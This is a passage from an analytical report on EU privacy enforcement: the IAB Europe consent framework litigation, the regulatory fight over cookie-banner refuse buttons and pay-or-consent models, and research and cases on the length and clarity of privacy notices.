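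In its decision of 2 February 2022, the authority found that the string was personal data, even though it contains no name. It also found that IAB Europe was a joint controller of the strings, which means that it shared legal responsibility for them with the companies using its framework. The authority extended this joint responsibility to what those companies later did based on the strings, including targeted advertising.

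On that basis, the authority found several breaches. IAB Europe had no legal ground for processing the strings. The consent that participants collected through the framework was invalid because the purposes were too vague, there were too many recipients for anyone to be properly informed, and withdrawal was ineffective. Participants could not rely on "legitimate interests" either, a ground that allows processing without consent if the person's interests do not outweigh the company's. The authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to prohibit participants from relying on that ground, prevent pre-ticked consent, vet participants strictly and make platforms inform users in a uniform way that complied with the GDPR. IAB Europe had two months to submit a plan and six months after its approval to carry it out, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay.

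IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, a section of the Brussels Court of Appeal. In an interim judgment in September 2022, the court found that the authority had not properly investigated whether the string was personal data, and it referred questions to the EU Court of Justice (Market Court, 2022). The authority still approved IAB Europe's plan in January 2023, then suspended its execution while the litigation continued.

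The Court of Justice answered on 7 March 2024 in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit*. It held that a TC String is personal data if someone can, by reasonable means, link it to an identifier such as the IP address of the visitor's device, even though IAB Europe cannot make the link without outside help. It also held that a trade body that sets binding rules for recording consent is a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and determines, with its members, why and how the processing happens, but that this responsibility does not automatically extend to what other companies later do with the data. The Court left the facts to the Belgian judges and did not rule on whether the banners had produced valid consent.

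On 14 May 2025 the Market Court (2025) annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds, then decided the case afresh and reached most of the same conclusions. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the court confirmed the infringements, the fine and IAB Europe's joint responsibility for users' recorded preferences. It rejected joint responsibility for processing that takes place entirely within the auction system. The judgment covers only version 2.0 of the framework, which IAB Europe had replaced two years earlier.

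Both sides presented the judgment as a victory. IAB Europe (2025) welcomed confirmation of its "limited role" and did not mention the fine. MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025) quotes Johnny Ryan, one of the complainants, as saying the judgment shows that the system "deceives hundreds of millions of Europeans". IAB Europe's account is accurate about the scope of its responsibility but omits most of what it lost. MediaPost's headline overstates the ruling, since the court had no jurisdiction over the version of the framework in use.

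IAB Europe (2026) reported in January that the Market Court had annulled the approval of the plan to correct the framework, because several of the plan's measures assumed the wider responsibility that the court had rejected. The authority had also failed to hear IAB Europe before approving the plan. The court sent the matter back for a new decision, almost four years after the first decision.

### What changed in the framework

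IAB Europe revised its standard before the courts had ruled. Version 2.2, released in May 2023, stopped vendors from relying on legitimate interests to personalise advertising and content, and added standard descriptions of the categories of data they collect. According to IAB Europe's *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024), these revisions responded to regulators' concerns and drew partly on the suspended plan. So the 2022 decision had some effect even though nobody enforced its orders.

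Version 2.3 followed in June 2025. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) gives 28 February 2026 as the end of its transition period. The string must now include a segment listing the vendors that the banner disclosed to the visitor. This makes the record more informative, but including a vendor in a list of several hundred is weak evidence that anyone read its name.

The number of vendors, which was central to the authority's objection, has risen by about a fifth since the decision. Individual sites can show fewer vendors, so the longer list does not prove that each banner got worse. But IAB Europe changed the permitted legal grounds and the data format much more readily than the open-ended auction that creates the need for so many consents. Veale and colleagues predicted this in 2022, arguing that no revision of the framework could make real-time bidding lawful unless the auction changed.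 The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) still finds much of the market's innovation out of line with the aims of EU privacy law, although it covers online advertising as a whole.

### The case for a common standard

IAB Europe calls the framework a best-practice standard that helps businesses comply. Having such a standard is reasonable because visitors see the same descriptions on different sites, hundreds of companies can read the same signal, and small publishers do not have to invent their own consent systems.

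Compatibility is the strongest of these benefits. Without a shared format, a website would have to send each vendor the visitor's choice separately, and refusals would probably get lost even more often. The format also made independent research possible. But compatible software passes on consent just as efficiently when the visitor never gave it, and every company that receives the false record may act on it.

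Common wording helps only if it is good. The Belgian authority found some of the standard purposes vague or even misleading, and the rules kept vendors from describing their own activities more precisely. A bad sentence in the framework appeared on every participating site, so it could mislead more people than a badly written notice on a single site.

There is little evidence on mistakes by small sites. Kancherla and colleagues found that compliance with the withdrawal rules was more common among sites with a recognised consent platform, which supports IAB Europe's position. But those sites were among the 200 most popular domains, not small publishers, and sites that buy consent software may differ from others in many ways. When the researchers examined how 251 sites with platforms stored and communicated consent, they found a possible violation on nearly half. The software may well prevent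 some errors that a small publisher would make alone, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

According to Digiday's *‘It was surprising’*, IAB Europe also planned to argue that the authority had judged the legal grounds without looking at particular cases. This objection has some merit, because a site that used the framework with five vendors might well obtain informed consent. It is less persuasive for sites with the long vendor lists that were typical.

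The other objection was that a broad definition of "controller" would discourage organisations from writing standards, since every standards body has an interest in the market it serves. Veale and colleagues anticipated this objection. Anyone can build a website using the web's public standards without permission or payment, while IAB Europe charges for membership, decides which vendors appear on the list and binds participants by contract. The Court of Justice's test also requires more than an interest in the market, so ordinary standards bodies would probably not count as controllers.

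### A private standard without legal force

The framework never had any official legal effect, so following it created no presumption that a company complied with the GDPR. Following a harmonised standard, by contrast, creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Companies relied on the framework because everyone they traded with did, and because making a mistake together seemed safer than making one alone. That was fairly sensible, since the fine comes to only about €50 for each company IAB Europe indirectly represents. The Belgian Data Protection Authority records IAB Europe's estimate that there are around 5,000 of them.

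The industry that wrote the standard also ran the audits, and the people whose consent was recorded had no vote on the standard. Outside researchers could test the consent strings in a browser but not the transfers between servers. More than seven years passed between the first complaints and the judgment that sent the corrective plan back to the authority. The authority was at fault for some of that delay, since better fact-finding in 2022 might have prevented the annulment. But the courts spent most of their effort on whether IAB Europe was responsible at all, which its members had little reason to settle while the framework was working for them.

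## Enforcement and the refuse button

While the Belgian courts considered who was responsible for a consent string, other authorities worked on the consent banner. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given but does not mention a refuse button. Courts and regulators needed several years to turn that requirement into a rule an inspector can check by counting clicks.

### Pre-ticked boxes in Planet49

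Planet49, a German company, ran promotional lotteries online. Its entry form had a pre-ticked box for accepting cookies used to advertise its partners' products. Consumer organisations sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice whether leaving the box ticked amounted to consent.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 1 October 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent to cookies, because a user who has to untick it to refuse has not actively agreed to anything (*Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent*, 2019). Pressing a button to enter a lottery does not count as agreeing to cookies either, because consent must be specific. The Court added that websites must tell users how long the cookies last and whether third parties can access them.

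The ruling on pre-ticked boxes probably surprised few people, since the preamble to the GDPR already gave them as an example of what is not consent. Yet more than half of the British sites that Nouwens and colleagues checked in the month before the judgment still ticked optional boxes in advance. Vague wording cannot explain this, because the preamble was clear, although not binding, and many companies still waited for a court to repeat it.

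*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) similarly concludes from several years of measurements that most websites quickly drop a design after a ruling against it, but that questionable designs can become popular while no ruling exists. Its current example is the small "x" that closes a banner without making clear whether the visitor has accepted or refused. That design was about as common as in data from 2022.

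### France requires an equal refusal

A banner with empty boxes and no refuse button would have satisfied the ruling on pre-ticked boxes. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, closed that gap with guidelines and a recommendation. It published them on 1 October 2020 and gave websites until 31 March 2021 to adapt, according to its *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023). It asked them in the recommendation to offer acceptance and refusal with the "same degree of simplicity" (quoted in JURIST's *France watchdog fines Google, Facebook €210M for cookie usage*, 2022).

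The CNIL then carried out 125 online checks and issued 94 orders to comply during 2021, closing each case once the website had corrected the problem. It gave the largest companies no such warning, because it thought they could not have missed the new rules and had the means to follow them. According to Data Protection Report's *Rejecting cookies should be as easy as accepting cookies* (2022), the CNIL fined Facebook €60 million on 30 December 2021 and Google €150 million the next day. DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022) reports that the fines concerned facebook.com, google.fr and youtube.com, where refusing cookies was harder than accepting them.

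Both companies had three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, after which they would owe €100,000 per day of delay. That comes to €36.5 million a year, which either could have paid, so the prospect of further fines probably mattered too. The CNIL says some of the international companies it sanctioned changed their practices across Europe.

The CNIL supported its emphasis on the opening screen by citing research in which 93% of internet users never went past it. The figure matches the American experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, and if that was the source, the evidence came from the clicks of 40 people. The conclusion is probably right anyway, but that is a small sample for a regulator to cite when fining companies €210 million.

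The CNIL could act this quickly because the GDPR's "one-stop shop" does not cover the cookie rule. Under the one-stop shop, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, and for Google and Facebook that country is Ireland. The cookie rule comes from the ePrivacy Directive and the national laws that implement it, so France could enforce its own law against both companies without waiting for the Irish authority. Between 2020 and 2022, the CNIL imposed eight cookie sanctions totalling €421 million.

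### What Europe's authorities could agree on

One country's recommendation left the question open in the rest of Europe. The campaign group noyb, based in Vienna, pushed for a common position. It filed several hundred complaints about banner designs with 18 authorities between May 2021 and August 2022, according to the CNIL's *EDPB adopts final report of outcome of the cookie banner task force* (2023). The authorities formed a taskforce under the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), met 13 times and adopted a report in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the GDPR began to apply.

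The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the Cookie Banner Taskforce* (2023) presents the taskforce's positions as a common denominator and a minimum threshold, so a banner that meets them can still break national law.

| Feature of the banner | Position of the authorities |
|---|---|
| Pre-ticked boxes | Never valid consent |
| Consent button with no refuse option on the same screen | An infringement for a "vast majority"; a few disagreed |
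| Refusal only through a link in the text or outside the banner | Invalid unless the link is visible enough to draw an average user's attention |
| Button colours and contrast | No general standard; each banner needs its own assessment |
| Cookies labelled "essential" | No stable list is possible, because cookies change too often |
| Withdrawing consent | Must be easy to find, but authorities cannot insist on a particular icon |

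The few authorities that disagreed about the refuse button pointed out that Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive does not mention one. The article does not mention an accept button either, only a requirement for consent. The majority inferred the requirement for a refuse button from the conditions for valid consent.

The authorities agreed on very little about colour. Their one example of a manifestly misleading design is a refuse button whose text has so little contrast that virtually nobody can read it. Most steering is subtler, like the highlighted accept button in the German experiments, and the taskforce left such designs to case-by-case review.

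By 2023, the duty had become close to a rule for features an inspector can count, such as ticks and buttons, but it was still an open-ended standard for anything that requires judgment. Article 14 of the AI Act might well develop just as unevenly. Authorities could soon agree that a system needs a visible override button but still disagree years later about whether the screen's design discourages people from using it.

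### Whether the banners changed

The refuse button did spread. Accept-only banners became more common between September 2018 and March 2019, but Dimova and colleagues found that they then declined steadily as banners with a refuse option replaced them. The decline began well before the French fines, so the fines cannot explain all of it.

Evidence that the fines played a part comes from a single supplier. In August 2022, a consent management platform added a "Reject All" button to the banner it showed to visitors covered by the GDPR. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) attributes this to the fines on Google and Facebook, so penalties against two companies changed the banners supplied by a third. Visitors from other countries continued to see the banner without the button. The supplier evidently added the button to comply with European law, not to improve its product.

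Fewer than 10% of visitors refused when refusing took more than one click, and 20% refused once a button let them do it in one. The difference is smaller than the 22 points in the American experiment, perhaps because visitors to real sites can ignore a banner or close it.

*ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) followed 2,400 domains for nine months and found that after enforcement events, the share with a "reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points and the share with pre-ticked boxes fell by 4.8 points. The sites had shown no clear trend beforehand, which makes it more likely that enforcement caused the change. Nine months is too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

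The CNIL also measured tracking on the 1,000 most popular websites in France. Between January 2021 and August 2022, the share that set more than six third-party cookies before the visitor had made any choice fell from 24% to 12%, and the share that set none rose from 20% to 29%. These figures are better than a count of buttons because they measure what the sites did to visitors' devices. But the CNIL had no comparison group of sites outside its reach, and it counted every third-party cookie, including some that a site may need to function.

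In the CNIL's surveys, 39% of French internet users reported refusing cookies in June 2022. The CNIL took the rising refusal rate as a sign that people were not suffering from consent fatigue. That conclusion seems hasty, since people can refuse out of habit as easily as they can accept. Acceptance of cookies for targeted advertising also rose, from 44% in December 2019 to 52% in June 2022, so not everyone who could refuse more easily wanted to.

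### The British review of 1,000 websites

The strongest evidence that enforcement works comes from the United Kingdom, which kept the EU's cookie and consent rules when it left the EU. In January 2025 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025), announced that it had checked the 200 most popular British sites and raised concerns with 134 of them. It planned to extend the review to the top 1,000.

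The ICO checked whether a site stored advertising cookies before the visitor could choose, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether the site stored such cookies without consent. In December, ICO (2025) reported that 979 of the 1,000 sites had passed their most recent test. Only 415 of those had passed without intervention, while the other 564 had failed at first and then improved. The remaining 21 sites were still failing.

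So 585 sites broke rules that had applied to them for years, and 96% of those corrected the faults after the ICO contacted them. The ICO wrote letters, opened investigations where letters did not help, and issued preliminary enforcement notices in only 17 cases. Most of these companies apparently complied because they knew somebody had looked at their website, without needing a fine or even a formal threat of one.

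The ICO was assessing the results of its own campaign. Because a site that passed in November could change its banner in January, the regulator has said it will test the sites again. The tests don't measure whether visitors understood what they were accepting. But they cover what happens after the click as well as how the banner looks, so the 979 passes are stronger evidence of compliance than the presence of a refuse button on each site would be.

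The ICO also approached the suppliers of consent software. Platforms that serve nearly 80% of the top 500 sites changed their products so that the banner options they offer comply by default. In 2020, Nouwens and colleagues had recommended starting with the suppliers.

Less popular sites get far less attention. The 2025 cross-country analysis, which found few banners minimally compliant, covered about 8,200 sites per country. A regulator that reviewed 1,000 a year would need about eight years to check all the sites in its country, unless changes by suppliers fixed many of the banners. A similar sweep under Article 14 would take much more work, because the ICO could test each site by loading it in a browser, whereas an authority cannot see from its own office how a bank's staff oversee a credit-scoring system.

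### Buttons that refused nothing

A site that displays a refuse button must also honour the refusal. When the CNIL inspected the clothing retailer Shein's site, shein.com, in August 2023, the banner offered "Cookie settings", "Reject all" and "Accept". But the site set advertising cookies as soon as visitors arrived, and it set new cookies and kept reading old ones after they refused. A further pop-up offered only acceptance. The CNIL fined Shein €150 million on 1 September 2025 (*Cookies placed without consent*, 2025). Shein had changed the site during the proceedings, so the CNIL did not order further changes.

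Shein's case is unusual only because the site is so large, with 12 million monthly visitors from France. Singh and colleagues tested EU cookie banners in 2025 and found that nearly a quarter failed to stop the site from setting cookies after a refusal. An AI system's override function could fail in the same way, for example if an employee's correction changed the score on the screen but a later step still used the original.

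On the same day, the CNIL fined Google €325 million, partly for cookies and partly for ads it had placed among users' emails in Gmail without consent. This time the cookie problem was in the process for creating a Google account. Lewis Silkin's *When the cookie crumbles* (2025) quotes the order, which gave Google six months to obtain valid consent there or face a penalty of €100,000 a day. A company can therefore fix the screen a regulator objected to and still have the same problem on another.

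In the largest French cookie case of autumn 2026, the CNIL fined two companies of the retailer Fnac Darty a total of €7 million on 22 October. They had tracked, without consent, what users of the Fnac app looked at, to recommend products and train the recommendation algorithm. The CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application* adds that the companies must show within a month that their new tool obtains consent where necessary, or pay €10,000 a day.

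The French campaign group PURR attended the hearing. Its *La CNIL se penche sur FNAC/Darty* (2026) reports Fnac's defence that it had initially chosen not to ask for consent to spare its users consent fatigue. The committee observed that the company's turnover had risen even after it retired the tracking tool at the end of 2024. According to PURR, the official presenting the case had proposed a €10 million fine, without an order or publicity. The committee imposed a lower fine but also issued an order and made the decision public.

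These cases are slow. Shein's fine came two years after the inspection, and Fnac's came three years after noyb complained. For simpler cases, the CNIL has a faster procedure in which one person decides and the fine cannot exceed €20,000. The CNIL used it 38 times between June and October 2026, with cookies among the grounds. Those fines could total at most €760,000, and the CNIL is not allowed to name the companies it fined.

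### Paying to refuse

A website can also provide a working refuse button but charge for using it. *Thou Shalt Not Reject* (2023) contrasts two news sites. The Guardian's British site displayed a regular banner, while the German magazine Der Spiegel offered a subscription where other banners have a button for refusal or settings. Charging for refusal satisfies a rule about the number of clicks, but it raises the original question again of whether consent is freely given.

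Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, turned fees for refusing personalised advertising into the central dispute about consent in Europe. It had long relied on legal grounds other than consent for this advertising. In July 2023 the EU Court of Justice largely rejected those grounds, but remarked that Meta could offer an equivalent service to people who refuse, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". That November, Meta gave European users a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on a phone.

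The European Data Protection Board responded in April 2024 with Opinion 08/2024, which concluded that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if they offer only those two options. The Board urged them to consider a free version with advertising that uses little or no personal data. It did not prohibit fees outright, and the phrase "in most cases" left Meta room to argue that its case was different.

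The European Commission then relied on another law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to users who refuse to have their data combined across services. On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for failing to do so between March and November 2024. The period ended in November because Meta had by then cut its prices and introduced a free version with "less personalised" advertisements, which the Commission was still examining.

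In December 2025, more than two years after Meta first asked its users to pay, the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to change the choice again. From January 2026, users in the EU could choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for advertising with limited personalisation. The Commission acknowledged Meta's commitment but did not declare that the new model complied with the law. It said it would gather evidence on how many people used it.

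A cautious reading is that a precise rule about one part of the screen doesn't change a company's reason for wanting consent, so the company will look for other ways to get it. The CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025) describes "cookie walls", which make access depend on accepting cookies, as a growing practice. The order of events also fits the idea that companies turned to charging for refusal because regulators had fixed the button, but the button rules don't explain all of these fees. Meta introduced its fee because it had lost its other legal grounds, and some publishers charged for refusal long before that.

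The law on cookie walls is still open-ended. The CNIL considers them lawful if consent is freely given, which means, among other things, that the company presents the alternatives in a balanced way. It has not set a maximum price, so authorities will have to argue about fees as they did about refuse buttons.

### The GDPR omnibus proposal

The Commission's GDPR omnibus proposal of November 2025 would write the refuse button into the GDPR, letting people refuse through a "single-click button or equivalent means". After a refusal, the website would have to wait six months before asking again. People could also set their preference once in their browser, which would signal it to each site automatically. Websites would no longer need consent for certain purposes the Commission regards as low-risk, such as measuring their own audience or keeping a service secure.

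EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts some of these aims but objects to much of the design. *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy*, its paper on the proposal, argues that a one-click refusal helps only if it stops the tracking, a point Shein's banner illustrates. EDRi also notes that the proposal makes a site wait six months after a refusal before asking again but doesn't limit how long an acceptance lasts, so someone who accepts might never be asked again.

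The browser signal drew the most detailed criticism. Websites would have 24 months before they had to respect it, and browser makers up to 48 months to build it. Media companies would be exempt, although news sites are among the heaviest users of advertising cookies. The proposal also leaves the meaning of the signal to later technical standards. EDRi expects negotiations over those standards to delay and weaken the signal, as happened with Do Not Track, an earlier browser setting that had no fixed legal meaning. Since much tracking now takes place on companies' servers, authorities would also struggle to check whether a company had obeyed the signal.

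EDRi's broader objection is that the Commission misunderstands consent fatigue. It blames the number of requests on tracking as a business model, manipulative design and weak enforcement, and thinks that fewer banners would leave all three in place. This explanation of the cause is persuasive, but it is not a reason to reject the browser signal. A person who has already decided to refuse would still benefit from not having to repeat that choice on every site.

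The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sums it up as fewer cookie banners, but not too few. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), the member states would shorten the waiting period to four months and also exempt cookies that measure contextual advertising or limit how often a person sees the same advertisement. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they dropped the obligation on browsers.

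With the shorter wait, a site that asks again as soon as it may could ask the same person ten times in three years, compared with four and a half years under the Commission's version. Each extra request is another chance to click "accept" by mistake. Both versions also depend on the site remembering the refusal. Sites usually store the answer in a cookie, so people who delete their cookies will look like new visitors and see the banner again.

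The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate a final text. The Parliament may struggle to agree, since its political camps were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026).

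## Privacy notices and the duty to be transparent

Most cookie banners link to a privacy notice, also called a privacy policy, where the company should explain what it does with people's data. The GDPR requires this explanation even from organizations that don't rely on consent, so banks, employers and hospitals have to write notices too.

### Twenty-one items in plain language

Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR require privacy notices to be both concise and complete. In *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies*, Cory, Raschke and colleagues (2025) break the required content into 21 items, a few of which apply only in some situations. They add that the controller must explain what people's rights mean and how to use them, not just list them.

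At 50 words per item, a company that uses data for a single purpose would need about 1,050 words for a full notice, or four minutes of reading. Most companies have several purposes, often with different legal grounds and recipients. Even if a lawyer wrote every sentence plainly, few people would call the document concise.

Drafters who have to choose between completeness and brevity will usually choose completeness, because a regulator can prove an omission much more easily than excessive length. A recent Italian case gives them another reason. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*, reports that the regulator fined the postal company in October 2026 over its notice to loan applicants. Deutsche Bank decided on the loans, but the notice did not tell applicants that the bank received their data. Poste defended its short text by citing "privacy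 fatigue", and the regulator rejected the argument.

Naming Deutsche Bank would have taken one sentence, so the case doesn't show that regulators punish brevity. The omission arose because the two companies' contract wrongly described them as each other's processors, companies that only handle data on another's behalf. Still, a lawyer who reads about the fine is more likely to lengthen a notice than to shorten it. Whoever writes instructions for use under the AI Act will have much the same incentive.

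### What the GDPR did to the text

In *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018) compared earlier and later versions of 6,278 English-language policies, about half of them from sites popular in the EU. Their software sorted each passage by topic and then checked what the policy covered and how specific it was.

The average EU policy grew by 35%, from 1,936 words to 2,621. The policies also covered more of what the law requires, with coverage of data retention improving by 52% and of people's access to their own data by 21%. On average, 59.3% of the later EU policies met each of seven requirements drawn from the British regulator's checklist. The lowest share, 41.3%, was for describing data obtained from other sources, although some companies may have had none to describe.

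Specificity improved much less. Averaged over eight measures, 25.2% of EU policies became more specific and 22.7% became less so. Linden and colleagues conclude that policies became more specific overall, which is a generous reading of a 2.5-percentage-point gap. They attribute the losses to companies that tried to cover more practices and described them in general terms. For instance, the American organisation behind hrc.org added a sentence about sharing personal information in a restructuring. The addition would count as an improvement on a checklist, but it doesn't specify which information would be shared.

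The same researchers found that EU privacy policies had become more attractive, but they had asked the 470 participants to judge screenshots without reading them. The finding is therefore weak evidence that anyone understood the policies better.

Privacy policies were already getting longer before the GDPR. In *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, Wagner (2022) analysed 56,416 English-language policies and found that the average length rose from 1,146 words in 2000 to 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. The law seems to have accelerated this growth. Between March and June 2018, policies that mentioned the GDPR grew by 928 words, compared with 159 words for those that did not.

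The average length of privacy policies depends heavily on which sites researchers include. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) gives a median of only 1,522 words for 2019, up from 876 in 2009. Wagner suggests that these figures are lower partly because the collection includes many less popular sites, which tend to have shorter policies. Policies grew much longer in both collections.

### Who can read them, and who does

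Wagner measured difficulty with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A score above 60 counts as plain English, and one below 30 suits university graduates. The median privacy policy in 2021 scored 31.8. Only 6.7% scored above 45, the standard Florida sets for insurance policies.

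The score measures the length of sentences and words, so it is only a rough guide to whether people understand a text. The average sentence had about 27 words. Cutting that to 15 would raise the median score by 12 points, to about 44, even if every vague phrase stayed. A regulator that set a minimum score could therefore get notices that have shorter sentences but are no more informative.

At 250 words a minute, the average privacy policy in 2021 took 17 minutes to read, and Microsoft's took 152. Wagner assumes, based on earlier research, that people visit 1,462 different sites a year, in which case reading every site's policy would take over 400 hours. *Motivating Users to Attend to Privacy* (2024) cites an estimate of at least 181 hours, so the total is very uncertain. On the higher estimate, someone who read for ten minutes every day would get through about 15% of the policies in a year.

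There is little good evidence on how many people read privacy notices. Wagner treats it as well known that most users do not, but gives no percentage. The survey *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025) cites a finding that 65% of online consumers decide not to register with a website because they believe its policy is incomprehensible. That is hard to reconcile with most people never opening a policy, unless they judge it by its reputation. The cookie experiments are better evidence because they recorded behaviour, and most participants in them did not even scroll through a list of companies. It is very likely that few people read full notices, but any exact percentage is doubtful.

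### Notices from 2024 to 2026

More recent measurements suggest that notices have remained long. The policies of 5G mobile operators averaged 4,085 words, with 28 words per sentence, according to *A BERT-based Empirical Study of Privacy Policies' Compliance with GDPR* (2024). By two readability formulas, they required about 14 years of education, which is more than many phone customers have.

*A Bilingual Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Policies* (Hosseini, Utz and colleagues, 2024) studied English and German policies and found that websites increasingly justified data collection by "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent. Visitors could learn this from the notice only if they recognised the term and knew what it allows.

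Switzerland revised its privacy law in September 2023, five years after the GDPR took effect, which makes it a useful test of what a new law changes. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino, 2026) examined privacy policies from more than 35,000 Swiss- and EU-facing websites before and after the revision. Swiss sites became more likely to mention people's rights, including rights that the GDPR, but not Swiss law, requires notices to mention.

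Some of those notices came from policy generators, software that drafts a notice for the website. About 18% of the local Swiss sites openly used one, and their disclosure rates were up to 15 percentage points higher. The most popular generators are free or cost around $100 a year. A generator is probably the cheapest way for a small business to produce a fuller notice, but the owner can publish the notice without checking what the website does with data. Nenadic and colleagues acknowledge that their method records whether a policy mentions an item, not how well the policy explains it.

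The research review *SoK* reports that 56% of privacy policies for browser extensions omitted at least one required piece of information.

### Google's scattered information

The CNIL fined Google €50 million on 21 January 2019 for inadequate transparency and invalid consent to personalised advertising. EDPB's *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019) traces the case to complaints filed by the campaign groups noyb and La Quadrature du Net in the week the GDPR began to apply.

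Google had published a great deal of information but spread the purposes, storage periods and categories of data over several linked documents. According to datenrecht.ch, users sometimes needed five or six clicks to see everything about how Google handled location data. The CNIL also objected that the descriptions of purposes were too general. Hughes Hubbard's *CNIL Fines Google €50 Million* adds that the CNIL treated Google's design choices as part of transparency and considered their actual effect on people.

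So the decision required information that was easier to find and more specific. A notice can meet both demands, but that doesn't make it shorter. The law firm MME responded by recommending a long-form privacy statement in a single document. This would reduce the number of clicks but give users more to scroll through. It is a natural way to read the case for anyone who mainly wants to avoid a fine.

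The Council of State (2020), France's highest administrative court, rejected Google's challenge to both the finding on transparency and the size of the fine.

### WhatsApp and seven years of proceedings

Ireland's Data Protection Commission began a general investigation into WhatsApp's transparency in December 2018, after complaints from users and non-users. Non-users had an interest because the GDPR also protects people whose data a company obtains from someone else.

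The Irish authority sent a draft decision to its European counterparts in December 2020. The authorities could not agree, so the dispute went to the EDPB, which ordered the Irish authority to find further infringements and raise the fine. The final decision, in August 2021, imposed fines of €225 million, a reprimand and corrective measures (eucrim's *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions*).

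The Irish authority held that people must be able to connect each use of their data with its purpose and legal ground. Separate lists of data, purposes and grounds are shorter, but readers cannot tell which items belong together. Linking them takes more text, which could inform those who read it but also makes people less likely to read the whole notice.

WhatsApp challenged the Irish decision in Ireland and the EDPB's decision before the EU's General Court, which dismissed the second action as inadmissible in December 2022. On 10 February 2026, more than seven years after the investigation began, the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that dismissal, held that the action was admissible, and sent the case back. Under its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), the General Court must still rule on the merits, including whether WhatsApp broke the transparency rules.

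Large fines for failing to inform people properly about the use of their data are rare. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB to probe into GDPR transparency and information obligations* puts the total fines for this type of infringement at €252 million by February 2025. That is too small to include both the WhatsApp and Google fines in full, so Google's was probably counted under another type of infringement. If the total includes WhatsApp's, the other fines add up to about €27 million.

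Regulators are now examining notices more systematically. EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026) announced in March that 25 national authorities would examine how organisations in various sectors comply with Articles 12 to 14, some through formal enforcement and others through fact-finding. The authorities planned to compare findings in the second half of the year and then draft a joint report, but no results were out by early December. The Board's report on its 2025 action, which covered the right to erasure, appeared in 2026, so 2027 seems a reasonable guess for this one.

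### Layers, icons and standard formats

A layered notice puts the main points on the first screen and the details behind links, which seems an obvious way to be both concise and complete. Linden and colleagues note that several companies had adopted layered notices, but their study does not show whether the layers helped, because their software could not easily analyse notices spread over several pages.

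Cookie banners provide some indirect evidence, since a banner with a short first page and longer pages behind it is a kind of layered notice. In the American experiment, people rarely went past the first page, but they accepted less often when that page showed more detail. Information that people see without an extra click can apparently change what they do, so the choice of what goes in the first layer is very important. A company that wants consent has a reason to put the reassuring parts there.

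Article 12 of the GDPR also allows standardised icons alongside the text. An icon saves reading only if people already know what it means, and it is hard to draw one for "we share your data" that distinguishes sharing with a delivery firm from sharing with 300 advertisers. Wagner describes software that links icons to statements in existing policies without needing the website's cooperation, but it cannot extract a storage period that the company never gave. Little of this evidence shows that icons leave people better informed.

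The evidence for tables is better. Wagner cites research in which they significantly improved comprehension, yet ordinary prose was still the norm in 2021. Linden and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which people understood conventional policies less well than simplified versions but thought the conventional ones offered more security. If that still holds, dense legal text reassures customers partly because they cannot follow it, so companies may have little reason to switch to tables.

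Privacy labels, which present the main facts in a standard form, have not become widespread either, according to Cory and colleagues.

An earlier standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), let a website publish its policy in a machine-readable form that software could compare with the user's preferences, so that people didn't have to read it. It was voluntary, few sites adopted it, and many of the files contained errors. In 2004, about 5% of the policies in Wagner's collection mentioned P3P, mostly to explain that the ordinary text took precedence. Companies were reluctant to be bound by a simple version, and they will probably be just as reluctant with any new format unless the law makes the simple version binding.

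### Readers other than the user

Privacy notices have a poor record of informing users. Companies met more of the requirements on paper after 2018, but there is almost no evidence that people understood more. Notices can still be useful to regulators, journalists and researchers, although the usual case against them is based only on their value to users. *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale* (2025) points out that mandatory disclosures reveal practices that outsiders often cannot otherwise observe.

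Researchers have used privacy notices to check whether companies do what they say. Wagner cites a study of mobile apps in which 40% behaved inconsistently with their privacy policies. Without the policies, the researchers could have recorded what the apps did but could not have compared it with what was promised. The growing use of "legitimate interests" also became visible because companies had to state their legal grounds.

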